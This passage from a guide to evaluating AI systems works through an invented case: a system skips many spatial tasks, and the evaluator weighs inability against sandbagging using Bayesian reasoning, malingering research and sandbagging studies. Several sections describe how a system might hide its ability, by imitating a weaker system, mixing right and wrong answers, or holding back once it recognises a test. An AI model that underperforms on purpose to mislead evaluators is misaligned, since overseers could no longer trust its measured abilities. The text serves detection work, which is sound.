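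A developer can run lesions and probes on its own models, but outsiders have to rely on its account of the results. An evaluator could still check a claim that a probe predicts the system's performance without seeing the weights. The evaluator would send the developer new tasks, ask for the probe's predictions in advance, and compare them with the system's results when it has to attempt every task.

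## A worked case: explaining one gap in a profile

This section applies these methods together to the system from the section on scoring. The system and all its results, including the new ones below, are invented. It skipped 120 of 200 four-option spatial tasks and got 72 of the other 80 right. When the evaluator made it attempt 40 of the skipped tasks, chosen at random, it got 10 right. She now wants to know why it skipped so many.

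She considers four explanations. The system may be unable to do the tasks (inability). It may avoid them because they are tedious (tedium). Its developer may have trained it to decline them (policy). Or it may be sandbagging, which means hiding that it can do them (withholding). The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Observation | Inability | Tedium | Policy | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
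| Skips by difficulty | More on hard tasks | Little change | Little change | More on hard tasks, if it imitates a weak system |
| Skips by length | Little change | More in long sets | Little change | Little change |
| Skips by sensitivity | Little change | Little change | More on sensitive tasks | Perhaps more on sensitive tasks |
| Accuracy on forced attempts | Near chance | Well above chance | Well above chance, if it answers at all | Below chance or near it |
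| Effect of a higher reward on that accuracy | None | Perhaps a small gain | None | A gain, if the reward outweighs the reason for hiding |

### Updating on five results

The system skipped 30 of the 100 easy tasks and 90 of the 100 hard ones. It skipped 59 of the 100 tasks that the evaluator had presented in short sets and 61 of the 100 in long sets. It also skipped 58 of the 100 tasks about harmless objects, such as furniture, and 62 of the 100 about sensitive ones, such as bank vaults. After the 40 forced attempts, she reran the same tasks in new sessions with three times as many points for a right answer, and the system got 11 right instead of 10.

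For each explanation, she estimates how probable each result would be if that explanation were true.

| Result | Inability | Tedium | Policy | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many more skips on hard tasks | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| No clear effect of length | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No clear effect of sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Forced score near chance (6 to 14 of 40) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
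| No clear gain from a higher reward | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **All five multiplied** | **0.467** | **0.003** | **0.004** | **0.084** |
| **Probability afterwards** | **84%** | **0.6%** | **0.8%** | **15%** |

Most of these numbers are guesses. The 0.9 for a forced score near chance is a calculation, since a system that guesses on all 40 tasks gets between 6 and 14 right about 90% of the time. The 0.5 beside it comes from research, described below, on people who fake impairments.

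She gives each explanation a starting probability of 25%. She then applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the numbers in each column and dividing each product by the sum of the four products, 0.558.

The forced attempts are the strongest evidence for inability. On their own, they would raise its probability from 25% to 56%, and no other single result would raise it above 42%. They favour inability by 9 to 1 over tedium and 9 to 1 over policy, but by only 1.8 to 1 over withholding. None of the other results separates inability from withholding any better.

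The answer therefore depends heavily on how likely the evaluator thought withholding was to begin with. If the evaluator had thought withholding a tenth as likely as inability, the final odds against it would be about 56 to 1 instead of 5.6 to 1. Denney (2008), in *Negative Response Bias and Malingering during Neuropsychological Assessment in Criminal Forensic Settings*, gives a clinical example. Suppose a test catches 80% of people who fake an impairment and clears 90% of those who don't. If 20% of the people tested are faking, 67% of those the test flags will be faking. If 70% are faking, 95% of those flagged will be.

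Multiplying the numbers also assumes that the results are independent once the explanation is fixed. The last two are not, because they come from the same 40 tasks. Denney gives clinicians a similar warning. If three tests each wrongly flag 10% of honest people, all three will flag the same honest person one time in 1,000 only if the tests are nearly uncorrelated. The overlap matters little here, since leaving out the reward result would still put the probability of inability at 80%.

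This reasoning also assumes that all 120 skips have the same cause. The system succeeded on 66 of the 70 easy tasks it attempted, so inability is a less obvious explanation for the 30 easy tasks it skipped than for the 90 hard ones. A random sample of 40 skipped tasks will include only about ten easy ones, so the evaluator may want to make the system attempt all 30.

### Why the reward result is weak

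A model may ignore a promised reward regardless of why its score is low. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, identified the preferences of seven models by having them choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of different groups of people. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Preferred outcomes did not produce reliably better work than less preferred ones in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Directly urging the models to do well improved the work in 25 of the 28.

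*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly found that telling agents about an incentive changed their behaviour only when the incentive also changed the scoring or the decision rule. The form of the incentive may also matter. Nahum and colleagues found that, for all but one model, threatening a loss of money improved the model's work more than promising a gain.

The evaluator should therefore put the reward into the actual scoring rule and tell the system plainly to try its best. If its accuracy then jumps, that is strong evidence against inability, but if its accuracy stays the same, she has learned little.

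### What a score below chance shows

Clinicians use forced-choice tests to check whether a patient is faking. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who claimed to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten in a row wrong, so the suspect almost certainly knew which set was worth more.

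The same reasoning applies to the 40 forced attempts. The system got 10 right, which is exactly the average for guessing. A system that guesses has a probability of only about 0.001 of getting 2 or fewer right, so a score that low would mean that something in the system was telling right answers from wrong ones. If the system avoided every right answer it recognised and guessed on the rest, a score of 2 would suggest that it recognised about 32 of the 40, because guessing on the other 8 would give 2 right on average.

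Psychologists disagree about whether a score below chance also proves intent. The *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* treats it as deliberate avoidance of the right answer. But researchers first used the method in the 1960s on people with conversion disorder, whose symptoms have no physical explanation and may not be deliberate. Denney reports that the psychologist Kyle Boone has raised this point, and concludes that the role of unconscious motives will probably remain unclear.

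An evaluator can often leave intent open, because the low score would already be evidence of hidden ability. But she has to rule out a consistent misconception. If nearly all the wrong answers are mirror images of the right ones, for example, the system is probably confusing clockwise with anticlockwise.

### Why a chance score does not rule out withholding

Many people who fake an impairment avoid scoring below chance. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in earlier experiments about 40% of fakers mostly chose wrong answers, while 45–50% mixed right and wrong answers to look as if they were guessing. Looking for scores below chance caught only 40–60% of fakers. The evaluator based the 0.5 for withholding on these figures.

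Small language models may not score below chance even when told to do badly. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three of them to underperform deliberately on ten-option questions in four subjects, and none scored below chance in any subject. Two models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse, but mainly by favouring the options labelled E and F. The first two were able to avoid right answers. When Cacioli instead asked for the answer least likely to be correct, they fell well below chance, in one case to 2.4% where guessing would give 10%.

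Cacioli then rotated the options in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). Llama still favoured the same positions, getting 72% of questions right when the right answer was at E and 4% when it was at A. An evaluator should therefore shuffle the options and count how often the system picks each letter. A strong preference for one letter can be a sign of either sandbagging or not trying.

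Orthey and colleagues tested two other ways to catch people who fake guessing. They asked students to pretend to be red-green colour-blind and to pick the green square from a red and a green one 100 times. Counting right answers did not separate the students from simulated guessers, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting switches between right and wrong answers scored 0.69, because people who try to look random switch too often.

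For a second group, the researchers made some squares fainter than others. This would make no difference to someone who really couldn't tell red from green, but it affected how often some students answered correctly. This check scored 0.70. The evaluator could similarly make some spatial tasks look harder without changing what they require, for instance by giving the shapes complicated names. If the system is only guessing, its accuracy should not depend on the names.

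She can also add some very easy tasks. Erdodi (2023), in *From "below chance" to "a single error is one too many"*, studied 470 patients who took two forced-choice memory tests. None scored below chance. But the tests were so easy that over 95% of patients who passed all the other validity checks got perfect scores, and all 40 patients with dementia scored above chance. On tests that easy, even a chance score is suspicious. *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder*, a 2026 review, lists unusually poor scores on simple items as another way to fail a validity test. For an AI system, the evaluator should choose tasks that similar models do well on, since those may not be the ones that people find easy.

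A score of 20 out of 40 would be harder to interpret, because the system might have partial ability or might be trying only some of the time. In *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, Bigler (2014) describes a similar problem with patients who score far above chance but below the pass mark. One man with severe damage to his frontal lobe scored 78% on a test with a pass mark of 85%. Bigler asks whether the injury had reduced his motivation, in which case his low score would not mean he was faking.

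### The tasks it did attempt

The evaluator also needs to check the 80 spatial tasks that the system chose to attempt. In every run so far, the system could write and run short programs with a code tool. Without the tool, it gets 30 of the 80 right instead of 72. Its verbal scores do not change, so the drop is probably not due to general disruption.

Guessing would get an average of 20 out of 80 right, and 30 or more only about 1% of the time, so the system seems to have some spatial ability without the tool, but not much. It may therefore be skipping the spatial tasks that it can't turn into a program. If so, it compensates for the weakness on some tasks and avoids revealing it on others. She can test this by checking whether the skipped tasks are harder to express in code.

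Her profile now needs two spatial estimates, one with the tool and one without. With the tool, the system would get about 51% right if it attempted everything. Without the tool, the figure could be anywhere from 15% to 75%, because she doesn't know how many of the 120 skipped tasks the system would get right. She therefore runs the 40 forced attempts again without the tool, and the system again gets 10 right. That suggests it would get about 30 of the 120 right, which would bring its total to about 60 out of 200, or 30%.

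| Spatial tasks | Right answers if it attempts everything | After correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| With the code tool | 51% (45–60%) | 35% (26–47%) |
| Without the code tool | 30% (24–39%) | 7% (0–19%) |

The ranges reflect the uncertainty from sampling only some of the skipped tasks. The last column uses the same correction for guessing as before. The first row applies to someone who will use the system with the tool, and the second applies to someone who will use it where it can't run code. To express the results as demand levels, the evaluator would fit a separate curve for each row.

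### The order of the checks

Running existing tasks usually costs little, while writing carefully matched new ones takes expert time, and retraining a model requires access that outsiders seldom have. A sensible order is therefore:

1. **Study the existing record.** This needs no new runs. The evaluator can compare skips by difficulty and see from the logs when the system used its tool. If many other models have taken the test, she can also look for a system that fails easy questions while passing hard ones.
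2. **Force a random sample of the skipped tasks.** She should include some tasks that the system attempted voluntarily and some very easy ones, shuffle the options, and tell it to try its best. With 40 skipped tasks and ten of each other kind, this takes 60 runs.
3. **Remove the tool.** Rerunning the 80 attempted tasks and the 40 forced ones takes 120 runs, plus a few verbal tasks to check for disruption.
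4. **Raise the reward.** This takes another 40 runs. It comes late because the most likely result, no change, is weak evidence.
5. **Write matched tasks that vary length and sensitivity.** These matter most if the system does well on the forced attempts, because the main question is then whether tedium or policy caused the skips. For the length check, she could copy Wang and colleagues, whose choices for most task types ranged from 5 items against 10 to 80 against 160.
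6. **Train a copy of the system on correct examples.** This is worth the trouble mainly when hidden ability would be dangerous.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested the check for models that fail easy questions while passing hard ones in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). It caught at least 80% of cases in which they had told a model to change its behaviour on only some questions, but also flagged 10% of ordinary models. An evaluator needs the model's earlier scores to detect a change that affects every question equally. The models in this study were exaggerating their caution about harmful requests, so the check may work less well on hidden spatial ability.

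Training on correct examples is the most direct test for withholding. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed in certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models. Prompting did not reliably bring out their full ability, but training on a single correct demonstration did. This training sometimes improved honest models too, so a gain after training does not prove that a model was withholding. Probes of a model's internals are another option, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that their results vary between models and carry over poorly from one kind of deception to another.

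### If the system recognises the test

The 84% probability of inability assumes that a system withholding its ability would often give itself away. A system that detects it is being tested may be more careful. Orthey and colleagues warned their students that tests would check whether their colour blindness was real, and 73 of the 79 who followed instructions then tried to mix right and wrong answers. If AI systems behaved similarly, the probability that a withholding system scores at chance would rise from 50% to about 92%, slightly higher than for a system that lacks the ability.

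A system that withholds its ability carefully might imitate a weak one by skipping mainly hard tasks and ignoring length, sensitivity and reward. The withholding column would then match the inability column, and each explanation would end at just under 50%. More forced attempts would not distinguish the two explanations, because both would predict the same results. Cacioli notes that methods based on accuracy failed in the auditing game because the sandbagging models successfully imitated weaker ones.

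*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that uses a series of scores instead of one. It assumes that evaluators stop an agent once it appears too dangerous, which gives the agent a reason to hold back. Cacioli points out that nobody has yet tried the test on real systems.

The right answers would still count, apart from lucky guesses. The system got at least 36% of all the spatial tasks right with the tool and 15% without it. But if it may have failed deliberately, its wrong answers and skips no longer limit how able it could be, so the upper end of both ranges rises to 100%. The evaluator would have to rely more on her initial estimate of how likely the system was to withhold ability. She might think withholding unlikely for tasks about arranging furniture, where the system has little reason to hide its ability, and more likely for tasks where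 success could lead a developer to restrict it.

She can also look for evidence outside the test. The AACN statement advises clinicians to compare patients' scores with what they do in everyday life, and to compare how they behave when they know they are being watched with how they behave when they don't. The evaluator could mix spatial tasks into ordinary work or, with permission, examine records of the system's normal use. If the system regularly solves the same kinds of task there with the same tools, she can rule out inability as the explanation, however badly it did on the test.
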